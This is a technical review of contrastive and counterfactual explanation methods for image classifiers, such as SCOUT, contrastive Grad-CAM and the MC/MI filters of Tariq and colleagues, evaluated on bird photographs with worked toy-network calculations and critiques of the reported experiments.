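The first is the map for the inferred class P. The second is the complement of the map for the target class Q, obtained by subtracting each value from the map's maximum. The third is an attribution map for s, a score of the network's confidence in its prediction.

Suppose a bird's body has an attribution of 0.9 for both P and Q, and its throat has 0.8 for P and 0.1 for Q. If 0.9 is the maximum of Q's map, the complement of that map is 0 at the body and 0.8 at the throat. With a confidence value of 0.9 at the throat, the product there is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58. The product at the body is 0 whatever the confidence value. Wang and Vasconcelos add the confidence map because attribution maps for similar classes usually cover much of the same object, and the confidence map is often sharper.

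This calculation gives a map of what supports P but not Q in the query. Repeating it on an image of class Q, with the classes reversed, gives the other half of the explanation. When a Laysan albatross is compared with a sooty albatross, the highlighted regions include the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in the Laysan albatross and black in the sooty albatross.

They compared SCOUT with the region swaps on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with labelled body parts. A highlighted part counted as correct if its recorded attributes, such as colour, differed enough between the two species. They tested random foils, as a beginner might choose, and similar foils, taken from the mistakes of a smaller network. "Matching parts" in the table measures how far the regions in the two photographs cover the same body parts.

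| Network and foil | Precision, swaps | Precision, SCOUT | Matching parts, swaps | Matching parts, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, random | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG16, similar | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, similar | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The precision scores for random foils are less impressive than they look, because the test counted the most dissimilar 80% of all combinations of part and species pair as correct. A part picked at random would score roughly 0.8. On similar foils, which are a harder test, SCOUT leads by 0.08 on VGG16 and 0.03 on ResNet-50. The regions covered only about 0.5% of the image on VGG16 and 2% on ResNet-50, because the exhaustive search was too slow for larger ones. When SCOUT highlighted 10% to 20% of the image, its matching-parts score rose to as much as 0.5.

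The difference in speed was much larger. SCOUT processed 26.5 images per second on VGG16 and 78.5 on ResNet-50, while the swap search processed 0.02 and 1.13. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, later measured an average of 16 seconds per image for SCOUT on ResNet-50 and VGG19, over 400 times as long as it originally took on VGG16. They don't explain the discrepancy. The original figures are plausible because SCOUT needs only a few backward passes, but its speed evidently depends on the implementation.

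### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their explanations could teach people to distinguish bird species. Learners classified photographs, and after a mistake they saw matched boxes on two photographs, one of the true species and one of the species they had chosen. They then took a test without help. Learners who saw these explanations along with the training examples did better than those who saw only the examples.

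Wang and Vasconcelos found two weaknesses in this design. The boxes left the rest of each photograph visible, so learners could have picked up the difference from other parts of it, and colour alone was enough to separate the two species. They repeated the experiment with two harder species, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, and darkened everything outside the highlighted regions. In a first test of 20 photographs, every student answered "Don't know". After studying ten pairs of birds with SCOUT's regions highlighted, students classified 95% of the test photographs correctly. The figure was 60% with random regions highlighted and 77% with the whole photographs visible.

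The comparison with whole photographs is the most informative, because those students could see everything SCOUT highlighted and more. But the main paper doesn't report how many students took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gap is. The teaching test also doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the classifier, since a map that marks a real difference between two species will help a learner even if the classifier relies on something else.

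### Changing what the gradient measures

Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, uses the gradient to measure how sensitive the inferred class's score is to each cell of each feature map. It averages these sensitivities over each map to get one weight per filter, multiplies each feature map by its filter's weight and adds the results. For class A in the toy network, these weights are proportional to the weights in A's logit, so filter 2, the beak filter, contributes to the heat map even though it favours neither class.

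Prabhushankar and colleagues keep this procedure but differentiate a different quantity. Instead of the score for P, they use the loss that training would assign if the correct class were Q. For a classifier this is −log p_Q, where p_Q is the probability of Q. If the network has only two classes, the sensitivity of this loss to filter k's pooled activation is

p_P (w_Pk − w_Qk)

where w_Pk and w_Qk are the filter's weights for the two classes. With A as P and B as Q, p_P is 0.95, and the four filters get weights of about 0.76, 0, −0.19 and −1.43. The beak filter drops out, and multiplying the weights by the pooled activations gives 95% of each value in the "A minus B" column of the earlier table. With more than two classes, the others also enter the loss in proportion to their probabilities, so the result is no longer a pure comparison of P with Q.

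The method also works when Q is the same as P. The map then marks whatever keeps the network from being fully confident in P. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, it marked the cat. For a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1, Q can be another rating. One distorted photograph of a lighthouse received 0.58. The map for "why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" marked distortion in the lighthouse, and the map for "why 0.58 rather than 1?" also marked the cliff and parts of the sky.

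The paper's only evidence is examples like these. Wang and colleagues later ran a numerical test. They blurred the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how fast the class score fell, then restored them to a blurred image and measured how fast it rose. On ResNet-50, the combined score was 37.6 for Grad-CAM, 39.3 for the contrastive version, 38.9 for SCOUT and 40.1 for their own method. The gaps were wider on VGG19, where the scores were 30.2, 35.8, 39.6 and 41.0 in the same order. These tests follow the score of a single class, so they measure how well a map explains "why P?" but not whether it separates P from Q.

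Contrast was used in backpropagation before 2020, as the title of *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) later placed the contrastive map in a wider family that includes a counterfactual map, which reverses the sign of Grad-CAM's gradients to highlight evidence against the inferred class. Here, "counterfactual" refers to a kind of heat map and doesn't involve searching for the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

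### Ranking single filters by the difference they make

Grad-CAM and its contrastive version add all the filters together into one picture. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already kept them apart. They choose a layer and a quantity q to explain. For "why P rather than Q?", q is the network's output for P minus its output for Q. The influence of an internal unit z_j is

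the average of ∂q/∂z_j over a chosen set of images

The set can be one image, all the images of a class or a whole collection. The measure is provably the only one that satisfies certain axioms, one of which is that an input's influence in a linear model must equal its coefficient.

Their main contrastive example compares "sports car" with "convertible" in VGG16. They ranked the feature maps of an intermediate layer by influence on the difference between the two outputs, then traced the most influential one back to the pixels that affected it. In most of the photographs, those pixels covered the top of the car. When they used the "sports car" output alone, the most influential units for one photograph responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has.

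Leino and colleagues also tested their rankings by removing units. For a given class, they kept the most influential of the 4,096 units in the first layer after the convolutions, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the network still recognised the class. With fewer than a quarter of the units, it recognised more of the images than the full network did. The share rose from 14% to 71% for chainsaws and from 65% to 95% for pelicans, with no false positives. As few as 1% of the units could match the full network. Units chosen for strong activation did worse, reaching 21% for chainsaws and 79% for pelicans, so strong activation is a poor guide to a unit's importance. They report these results for only five classes, and the ranking used each class's own output rather than the difference between two classes' outputs.

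Tariq and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first study of how concepts learned by individual filters matter for "both counterfactual and contrastive explanations". If they mean the first contrastive study of single filters, the claim is wrong, because Leino and colleagues' sports-car example ranks individual feature maps by their effect on one class over another. Leino and colleagues also anticipated the idea behind MC filters by setting all but a few units to zero, although they did this for whole classes and in a later layer.

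Tariq and colleagues still have a narrower claim because of the word "both." Influence is a derivative, so it measures the effect of a very small change. In a network with further layers, it may poorly predict the effect of reducing a filter's full response to zero. MI filters are meant to find the smallest change to a filter that would give one image another class, which Leino and colleagues never look for. More recent work has moved to units larger than filters, such as the concepts that Canizales and colleagues use.

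### What the image lacks

Filter 4 in the toy network does not respond, and this missing response is half of the answer to "why A rather than B?". Contrastive Grad-CAM gives the filter the largest weight of the four in magnitude, −1.43, but multiplies it by a feature map of zeros, so the filter adds nothing to the heat map. SCOUT's map of the query also leaves it out, because SCOUT's attributions multiply sensitivities by responses too. A heat map built this way can only mark places where some filter responded.

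Prabhushankar and colleagues describe a case that seems to contradict this. They report that when a "no right turn" sign is compared with another traffic sign, the contrastive map highlights the missing bottom part of the arrow. A map can do this if some filter responds to the blank area or to the edge where the arrow stops. But the map shows only a location and would highlight a part that is present in the same way, so a reader needs to know what the other sign looks like to tell that something is missing.

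Influence-directed explanations come closer, because they rank filters by influence without multiplying by the filter's response. In the toy network, the influences on A's logit minus B's are 0.8, 0, −0.2 and −1.5, so filter 4 has the strongest influence, and it counts against A. (Leino and colleagues use probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same order here.) The ranking therefore includes the missing feature, but the method's usual picture of it would be empty. The method draws a filter by finding the pixels that affect it, and small pixel changes generally don't affect a filter whose negative sums the network has replaced with zero.

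SCOUT and the region swaps avoid the problem by using a second photograph that contains the missing feature. This photograph has the same role as Jones in Lipton's example of Smith's illness. SCOUT marks the feature in the second photograph but doesn't test whether adding it to the query would change the class. The swaps do test this, but they also bring in everything else in the same cell.

Wang and colleagues don't need a second photograph because they alter the pixels of the query image itself. They lower the logit for P and raise the logit for Q while holding the other logits steady, and they limit the total size of the change. They then compare the weighted feature maps for Q before and after the change, and draw one map of where evidence for Q grew and another of where it shrank. For the question "why flamingo rather than spoonbill?", the map of growing evidence highlighted the head.

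In a study with 100 students, these paired maps received an average confidence rating of 4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for Grad-CAM. The rating measures how convincing the students found the maps, not whether the maps were correct. The altered images also come from an optimiser designed for adversarial attacks, so the increase in evidence may come from a pattern people can't see. The map of that increase is laid over the original photograph, which doesn't contain the feature.

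## Explaining by switching filters on and off

Instead of drawing a missing feature into the image, one can raise the activation of the filter that detects it and compute the class again. Tariq and colleagues based their method on this idea and published it in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022 and as a preprint in January 2025. For each image, the method looks for the MC filters, which keep the inferred class when all other filters are set to zero, and the MI filters, which produce the target class when their activations are raised.

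The classifier is a VGG16 network that Tariq and colleagues retrained on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They replaced the dense layers that normally follow the convolutions with global average pooling, so each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 filters' pooled activations, as in the four-filter toy network. They started with weights learned on ImageNet, trained the new output layer for 50 passes through the data, and then trained the whole network for another 150. The network classified 99.0% of the training images correctly but only 69.5% of the test images.

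### One trained layer for each explanation

With 512 filters there are 2⁵¹² possible sets, far too many to try, so Tariq and colleagues train a small explanation model that predicts a set in one step. The model is a single dense layer that computes 512 weighted sums of the 512 pooled activations, one sum for each filter. The classifier's weights stay frozen.

For the MC filters, a sigmoid function squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1, and a threshold then sets everything below 0.5 to zero. A sum of 1.2 becomes 0.77 and survives, while a sum of −0.4 becomes 0.40 and drops to 0. The 512 results form a mask. If m_k is the mask's value for filter k and a_k is the filter's pooled activation, the classifier's last layer receives

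m_k a_k

in place of a_k. Training needs the values between 0.5 and 1, because a strict choice between 0 and 1 would give it no gradient to follow. When the model explains an image after training, every surviving value becomes exactly 1, so the mask only switches filters on or off.

The model for the MI filters has no sigmoid. It sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones as they are, which gives an amount u_k for each filter. The last layer then receives

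a_k + u_k

and the MI filters are those with a u_k above zero. Since no amount is ever negative, the model can strengthen the evidence for the target class but can't weaken any filter that supports the inferred class. Dhurandhar and colleagues restricted their pertinent negatives in the same way, to additions only.

Each class needs its own pair of models. The MC model for "red-winged blackbird" trains on photographs of all the species, with the goal of making the classifier output "red-winged blackbird" for every one. The MI model for "bronzed cowbird" trains on the same photographs with "bronzed cowbird" as the target. Covering all 200 species would take 400 trained layers. Neither model receives the inferred class as an input, so any contrast between the two classes must come from the activations.

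### What the training rewards

The loss for the MC model has three terms:

L_MC = L_CE + λL₁ − L_logits

The first is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output after masking and the class c that the model is meant to preserve. Averaged over the m images in a batch, it is

L_CE = −(1/m) Σ [c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

where c is 1 for the desired class and ĉ is the probability the masked network gives it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.998 costs 0.002, so this term keeps rewarding confidence long after the class is right.

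The second term, L₁, sums the mask's values over all filters and images, which penalizes every filter left on. Its weight λ was 2 for the reported MC explanations.

The third term is meant to favour filters that contribute a lot to the class's logit. With w_ck as the weight of class c on filter k, the preprint defines it as

L_logits = −Σ |m_k a_k w_ck|

This definition already has a minus sign, and the total loss subtracts the term again. Taken literally, the two signs cancel, and training would push the contributions down. The reported results suggest that this is only an error in the write-up. On the training images, the logit term was −0.313 when the loss included it and −0.275 when it didn't, so training did make it more negative, as it would if the sign applied once. The absolute value is also odd, because it rewards a filter with a weight of −2 as much as one with a weight of 2. The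 cross-entropy discourages choosing negatively weighted filters, but the third term does not.

Leaving out the logit term made little difference to the number of filters. On the test images, the masks kept an average of 14.9 filters without the term and 16.0 with it. Including the term lowered the cross-entropy from 0.678 to 0.568, because the extra filter or so made the masked network more confident.

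The MI model uses only two terms:

L_MI = L_CE + λL₁

Here the cross-entropy is for the target class, L₁ is the sum of the amounts u_k, and λ is 1. The sum penalizes the size of the changes as well as their number, so it is the same kind of distance as the sum of absolute changes in Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals.

### A blackbird that could have been a cowbird

Tariq and colleagues examine one test photograph of a red-winged blackbird, which the network recognised with 99.9% confidence. The MC model kept 13 of the 512 filters, and with those alone the confidence was still 99.8%. To see what a filter responds to, they enlarge its feature map to the size of the photograph and lay it over the bird. Of the three MC filters with the strongest activations, filters 295 and 399 respond around the red spot on the wing, and filter 5 responds to the belly.

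The counterfactual class was the bronzed cowbird, one of the network's top three classes for the photograph. Raising the MI filters made the network classify the photograph as a bronzed cowbird with 99.9% confidence. On photographs of cowbirds, filter 15 responds most to the red eye and filter 158 to a bluish tinge on the wings. A third MI filter, 297, responds to the black neck, which both species have, and the model raised it less.

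Tariq and colleagues then checked this interpretation by painting the two features onto the blackbird. Changing the eye colour did not affect the predicted class. Adding a bluish patch to the wing changed the class to "bronzed cowbird" with a probability of 53%, and making both changes raised the probability to 82%.

This check is itself a pixel edit, although they present avoiding such edits as an advantage of their method. It's useful because raising a filter's output inside the network can't show that any real plumage would raise it. But it tests their description of the filters more than the filters themselves. They don't report whether filters 15 and 158 responded more strongly after the painting, so the blue patch may have worked through other filters. A patch on the wing might also have hidden part of the red spot, which would have weakened the evidence for "blackbird" instead of adding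 evidence for "cowbird". A neutral-coloured patch of the same size would have helped separate the two effects. The eye result is harder to explain, because filter 15 was among the top three MI filters, yet painting its feature alone changed nothing.

Tariq and colleagues also reverse the comparison, using a photograph of a cowbird with the blackbird as the target class. The MI filters pointed to the red wing spot that the cowbird lacks. SCOUT's heat map covered parts that look alike in the two species. They count this as a failure and also object that SCOUT explains both classes from the same photograph. However, the comparison leaves out the second map that Wang and Vasconcelos draw on a photograph of the target class, where the red spot would be visible.

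### A blackbird mistaken for a warbler

A wrong decision is a better test of an explanation, because the cause of the error has to be found. The network classified one photograph of a red-winged blackbird as a myrtle warbler, with a probability of 92%. The most strongly activated MC filter for "myrtle warbler", filter 504, responded to tree branches in the background. It also responded mainly to branches in the three warbler photographs that activate it most. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the filter is unreliable and that the network had learned to associate branches with warblers.

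The MI model for the true class raised the activations of 13 filters, and the network then predicted "red-winged blackbird" with a probability of 91%. Two of these filters, 44 and 131, respond to the red spot in other photographs of the species. The spot on this bird was orange. When Tariq and colleagues made it red, the network predicted the correct class with a probability of 96%.

They name two causes for the mistake, the branches and the colour of the spot, but they tested only the colour. They did not paint out the branches or switch off filter 504 alone to see whether the prediction changed. The evidence that the branches contributed is that filter 504 was highly active and belonged to the MC set. But a highly active filter can have little effect on the difference between two classes, as filter 2 does in the toy network.

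The same photograph also supports SCOUT more than Tariq and colleagues allow. SCOUT's map marked the coloured spot as what made the bird a warbler rather than a blackbird. They reject this because the spot is a feature of blackbirds. Yet recolouring the spot reversed the decision, so SCOUT had marked a region that affected it. An orange patch may also count in favour of the myrtle warbler, which has patches of yellow. The heat map couldn't show how the spot needed to change, however. The MI filters were more informative about this, because they suggested that the spot should have been red.

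### What a kept prediction is worth

The 99.8% confidence from 13 filters may be weaker evidence than it seems that those filters explain the photograph, because the MC model for blackbirds was trained on every species. Tariq and colleagues also report the model's performance on all 5,794 test images, only 30 of which show a red-winged blackbird.

| λ | Test images classified as "blackbird" after masking | Average filters kept | Cross-entropy |
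|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 21.9 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 16.0 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 98.1% | 11.4 | 0.973 |

With λ set to 2, the value used for the explanations, the model made the network classify 99.1% of all test images as red-winged blackbirds just by switching off filters selected for each image.

The toy network shows how this can happen. It classifies its image as A, but if only filter 3 stays on, A's logit is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, so the classification changes to B. Filter 3 barely responds to the image, but with the other filters off, its weak response is enough to put B ahead.

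This holds for any linear last layer. When only one filter remains, each class's logit is the filter's activation multiplied by that class's weight (ignoring any constants), so the network predicts the class with the largest weight, however faint the activation. A single faintly active filter would therefore be enough to preserve or produce the prediction "blackbird" if that class had the largest weight of the 200 on that filter. If the network has such a filter, the smallest set that preserves the decision contains one filter, not 13. The MC model keeps more because its loss also rewards confidence.

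A kept prediction is thus weak evidence about one image, since almost any image would have passed the same test. The confidence is more informative. If the cross-entropy in the table is the negative logarithm of the blackbird's probability, 0.568 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% over all the images, well below the 99.8% for the blackbird photograph. With a λ of 4, the same calculation gives 38%. Tariq and colleagues don't report how the confidence on the 30 blackbirds compares with the confidence on the other images, which would show how much the masks depend on what is in the picture.

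The table also shows that the "minimum" in "minimum correct" depends on λ, which has no single correct value. Raising λ from 1 to 4 halves the number of filters but lowers confidence.

### The cheapest addition

A similar question for the MI filters is how much their choice depends on the image. Tariq and colleagues use a trained layer to choose them, but when the logits are computed directly from the pooled activations, simple algebra gives the smallest addition exactly, at least for two classes.

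Let P be the inferred class, Q the target class and M the lead of P's logit over Q's. For each filter, let

d_k = w_Qk − w_Pk

be the amount by which Q's weight exceeds P's. Adding u_k to each filter reduces the lead from M to M − Σ d_k u_k, so the class changes once

Σ d_k u_k > M

The cost is the total amount added, Σ u_k, which is what the L₁ term charges for. Now let D be the largest of the differences d_k, and suppose it is positive. Since no amount is negative,

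Σ d_k u_k ≤ D Σ u_k

The total added must therefore exceed M/D. Adding all of it to the filter whose difference is D is the only way to get arbitrarily close to that limit, because the same amount added to any other filter reduces the lead by less.

The weights alone determine which filter this is, so for these two classes every image of P gets the same filter. The image affects only the lead M, and therefore how much to add.

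In the toy network, with A as P and B as Q, filter 4 has the largest difference, 1.5. The formula therefore gives the same smallest change as before, an addition of just over 3.0/1.5 = 2 to filter 4. If the image had already activated filter 4 at a strength of 1, the lead would have been 1.5, and the smallest change would still have been to raise filter 4, by just over 1. An MI filter may therefore represent a feature that the image already has, but not strongly enough for the network to predict Q.

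Higher confidence requires a larger addition. With two classes, a probability of 99.9% requires a lead of ln 999, or about 6.9. B trails by 3.0, so it must gain 9.9 in total, which takes an addition of 9.9/1.5 = 6.6 to filter 4. This is more than three times the addition needed to change the class. An addition that reaches 99.9%, as the one for the cowbird did, is therefore not minimal.

The overshoot comes from the loss. Minimising the cross-entropy plus λ times the total added still puts everything on the same filter, and the best amount (if adding anything is worthwhile) is the one at which

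p_Q = 1 − λ/D

where p_Q is the target class's probability. The final confidence is then the same for every image, because it depends on λ and the weights. In the toy network, 99.9% corresponds to a λ of 0.0015. With a λ of 0.9, the optimum would stop at 40% and the class would not change at all. (These values of λ are not comparable with the one Tariq and colleagues chose, since their penalty may be on a different scale.)

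With 200 classes, the smallest addition that changes the prediction depends more on the image. The cowbird's score must exceed every other species' score as well as the blackbird's, and a filter that raises it relative to the blackbird's may raise some third species' score even more. Each additional species adds a condition of the same form as the one above. Finding the smallest addition is then a linear programme, a standard type of problem that ordinary solvers handle quickly. The solution can involve several filters, and it can differ between images because the species with the closest scores differ. The 13 MI filters in the warbler case are therefore not a mistake in themselves. But a solver could compute the exact optimum for any image from the classifier's weights, with no trained layer, and Tariq and colleagues don't compare their additions with it.

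### Disabling a species' filters

The main numerical evidence for the MC filters comes from switching them off. Tariq and colleagues ran the MC model on all the test photographs of a given species and collected every filter the model selected. For the red-winged blackbird, the model selected 31 filters in total, and it selected filters 44, 147 and 364 for nearly every photograph. They then disabled all the collected filters and measured the species' recall, the share of its photographs that the network classified correctly. For comparison, they disabled about 40 filters at random. Before any filters were disabled, the network's accuracy across all species was 69.5%.

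| Species | Recall before | Recall, MC filters off | Recall, random filters off | Overall accuracy, MC filters off | MC filters disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 31 |
| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 37 |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 33 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 67.4% | 43 |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 44 |

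The effect is too large to be due to chance. With about 30 test photographs per species, each photograph accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and the number of blackbird photographs classified correctly fell from 28 to 9. The small sample matters more for the comparison with random filters, whose effect Tariq and colleagues call negligible. For four of the species, the random change altered the number of correct classifications by at most one, but for the myrtle warbler that number fell from 16 to 12.

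A more serious weakness is that the random filters aren't matched to the MC filters for activation. Many of the 512 filters hardly respond to a given species, so disabling them changes little or nothing. In the toy network, switching off filter 1 lowers A's logit from 5.7 to 1.7, while switching off filter 4 leaves it unchanged. The loss selects MC filters partly for their large contributions to the class's logit, so disabling them is bound to lower it. A fairer control would disable filters that respond just as strongly to blackbirds but aren't in the MC set. Leino and colleagues came closer to this when they compared their influential units with strongly active ones. Tariq and colleagues also measured recall on the same photographs from which they had collected the filters.

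They conclude that the MC filters represent features "exclusive to that class", but their overall accuracy figures show that the classifier also uses these highly selective filters for other species. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.6% on 5,794 photographs, a loss of about 110 correct answers, of which only 19 were for blackbirds. The other 91 or so were spread over 199 species, an average loss of about 1.6 points per species, compared with 63 for the blackbird. Filter 147 is one of the most active MC filters for blackbirds, and it also appears in the explanation of why a bronzed cowbird is classified as a cowbird.

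The test also shows only that recognizing a species as a whole depends on a collection of filters, whereas an MC set is by definition supposed to be enough to classify one photograph. Filters can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse, and a filter may matter for most blackbirds but not for the one in a particular photograph.

Later work has relied heavily on this table. *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) uses the same MC and MI formulas and adds a decoder that turns the altered filters into pictures. It cites the earlier recall figures as evidence that the filters are faithful instead of running a new test. Its own classifiers classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, so that evidence comes from a different network and different images.

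### Bird parts and satisfied users

Tariq and colleagues also scored their explanations with a test Wang and Vasconcelos devised for SCOUT. The test uses the labelled body parts in CUB. Recall is the share of the parts distinguishing two species that fall inside the highlighted region, and precision is the share of the parts inside the region that distinguish the two species. The foil was either a random species or the network's second choice, and the photographs came from five species.

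| Method | Recall, random foil | Precision, random foil | Recall, second choice | Precision, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| SCOUT | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| MC filters | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The MC filters beat SCOUT on all four scores and have the best recall throughout, though Grad-CAM matches or exceeds their precision. The differences are small and come from a handful of species. Wang and Vasconcelos also warn that the comparison is fair only if the regions are the same size. Tariq and colleagues don't say that they equalized the sizes, and they attribute Grad-CAM's precision to its larger regions.

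SCOUT's precision is also lower here than in its original evaluation on VGG16, where it was 0.84 for random foils and 0.64 for similar ones. The two studies used separately trained networks and chose similar foils differently, so their figures need not agree. Still, the MC filters' advantage in precision over SCOUT is smaller than the difference between SCOUT's two results.

The test has another problem specific to MC filters. It rewards regions that separate P from Q, but the MC model is not given Q. The model therefore produces the same region for every foil, and only the list of correct parts changes. A good score means that the features that make a bird look like its own species often also distinguish it from other species. The MI filters do depend on the target class, but the comparison leaves them out. Tariq and colleagues also point out that the list of correct parts for the red-winged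 blackbird and the bronzed cowbird contains only the eyes, although the wings differ in colour and pattern.

The user study had 30 participants with a limited understanding of computer vision and 10 who regularly train convolutional networks. Participants first saw a sample decision, photographs of the two classes, and explanations from all three methods with a note on how to read them. They then looked at ten test images with explanations and rated each method for understandability, usefulness and confidence.

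The experts gave the filter explanations average ratings of 4.5, 4.2 and 4.4 in that order, compared with 3.7, 3.5 and 3.6 for Grad-CAM and 3.0, 2.8 and 2.8 for SCOUT. The non-experts' ratings differed less between methods, with 3.9, 3.8 and 4.0 for the filters, 3.7, 3.6 and 3.6 for Grad-CAM, and 3.4, 3.1 and 3.3 for SCOUT. Tariq and colleagues suggest that experts already know what a filter is, while other people may find a heat map sufficient because it is pleasant to look at.

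The paper gives the rating scale as 0 to 4 but reports an average of 4.5, which is impossible on that scale. A scale of 1 to 5 would fit the figures, but the paper doesn't mention one. The 30 non-experts' ratings varied by about one point around the average, so a lead of 0.2 over Grad-CAM in understandability could easily be chance. The experts' preference is clearer, but there were only ten of them. The study also measured satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the classifier. Asking participants to predict the network's answers on new photographs would have tested whether they understood the network.

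### Removing one filter at a time

Tariq and colleagues suggest that MC and MI filters could help detect adversarial attacks, but leave this for future work. In *CausAdv*, Debbi (2024) pursues the same goal with a simpler edit. He removes each filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 on its own and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. He calls this drop the filter's counterfactual information, and calls the filter causal if the drop is above zero. "Counterfactual" here means the effect of removing a single filter, without specifying a target class or searching for the smallest change.

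In the toy network, removing filter 1 lowers A's probability from 0.95 to 0.45. Removing filter 2 has no effect, and removing filter 3 raises the probability by about 0.01. Removing filter 4 also has no effect, because it was already inactive.

Debbi expects an attacked image to have an unusual list for its class. His prototype for each class is the image that the network classifies most confidently. On ImageNet, he treats an image as suspicious if its predicted class is not among the five classes whose prototypes have lists most similar to its own. He tested this on 6,000 photographs, six from each class, and on attacked versions of them. The method flagged every image altered by the BIM attack, 82% to 91% of those altered by the related attacks FGSM and PGD, and about 66% to 68% of those altered by the C&W and Square attacks.

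It also flagged 29.82% of the unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in only ten classes, where he used a fixed similarity threshold, the false alarm rate fell to 10.14% and detection rates ranged from 70% to 88%. The reported precision of about 75% on ImageNet assumes equal numbers of attacked and clean images. If one image in a hundred were attacked, about 97% of the alarms would be false even at a detection rate of 91%.

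The detection rates also count failed attacks. Targeted C&W changed the class of 1,998 of the 6,000 photographs, but its detection rate covers all 6,000. On CIFAR-10, targeted BIM succeeded on only 609 of 10,000 images, yet the method flagged 88% of all 10,000. Since most of these images had kept their class, the method must have been reacting mostly to the added noise.

The perfect result for BIM may simply reflect the network's extreme confidence on these images. Debbi found that removing any single filter had no effect on the probability, and he takes this to mean that the images contain no causal features. But if one class leads by 20 logits and removing a filter takes away 3.2, the lead is still 16.8 and the probability changes by less than one part in ten million, even though the filters together produce the class. The logit doesn't level off in this way, so measuring how far it falls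 would show whether the filters contribute to the class.

Removing filters one at a time also does not reveal what an image lacks, as filter 4's zero shows. More recent work replaces parts of the network's internal representation as well as removing them. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits learned directions, which combine many filters, at chosen positions in a ResNet18 network. One photograph was classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing the road from the internal representation left the class unchanged, but replacing it with the encoding of a building changed the class to an outdoor view of an apartment building, with 22% confidence. In a second edit, removing the building also left the class unchanged, but replacing it with an aeroplane changed the class to "runway", with 57% confidence.

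## Generating an image of the other class

Editing a classifier's filters can change its prediction from "blackbird" to "cowbird", but the edit produces new activations, not a picture. The two main ways to get a picture both use a second trained network. One is to change the activations and turn them back into pixels with a decoder. The other is to use the classifier's gradient to push an image generator's output towards the target class. In both cases, a detail in the picture may come from the second network and not from the classifier.

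### Decoding the edited filters

Khan and colleagues built a decoder to make MC and MI filters visible. Their method, FCVE, trains the decoder D to rebuild each training image x from C(x), the features in the classifier's last convolutional layer. The classifier's weights stay frozen, and training minimises the average of

|x − D(C(x))|

over the training images. Khan and colleagues then apply the MC and MI changes to the features and decode the result.

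The decoder redrew a handwritten 7 as a 9 when 9 was the target class. It turned a 9 into an 8 by adding a line, and a 6 into a 0 by leaving out part of the stroke. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothes, it turned T-shirts into long-sleeved pullovers. The T-shirts also lost their printed patterns, and Khan and colleagues suggest that shape matters more than pattern for telling these two classes apart. But decoders trained on average pixel error often blur fine detail even when no filters are edited. Decoding the same T-shirts with their filters unchanged would have shown whether the edit removed the patterns.

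The MI amounts also don't specify where a pattern should appear in the generated image, because they apply to pooled activations, which don't record position. Raising filter 4's average by 2 in the toy network could mean adding 2 to every cell of its two-by-two map or adding 8 to one corner. Khan and colleagues don't explain how they spread the increase over the map. The location of a new sleeve or stroke may therefore depend on that choice and on the decoder's training, rather than on anything the classifier computed.

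### Validity, closeness and realism

Researchers judge generated counterfactuals by three properties:

- Validity, or the flip rate, is the share of generated images that the classifier assigns to the target class.
- Closeness is the distance between the generated image and the original. The simplest measure is the average absolute difference between their pixels. Another, LPIPS, compares the activations that the two images cause in a separate network, which matches human judgements of similarity better.
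- Realism is usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones.

To compute FID, one passes both sets through a network and records its features. With μ and Σ as the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and μ′ and Σ′ as those of the generated images,

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in spread. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in generated ones, FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Lower is better.

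To explain the decision, an image must be valid, close to the original and realistic. Adversarial noise is valid and close but not realistic, a photograph of some other object from the target class is valid and realistic but not close, and the original image is close and realistic but not valid. Khan and colleagues report closeness and realism for FCVE and four earlier methods. Two of these, ExpGAN and C3LT, rely on image generators. The other two are the Contrastive Explanations Method of Dhurandhar and colleagues and the region swaps of Goyal and colleagues.

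| Method | Distance, digits | Distance, clothes | FID, digits | FID, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGAN | 0.074 | 0.135 | 41.12 | 76.52 |
| Contrastive Explanations Method | 0.016 | 0.013 | 50.03 | 96.87 |
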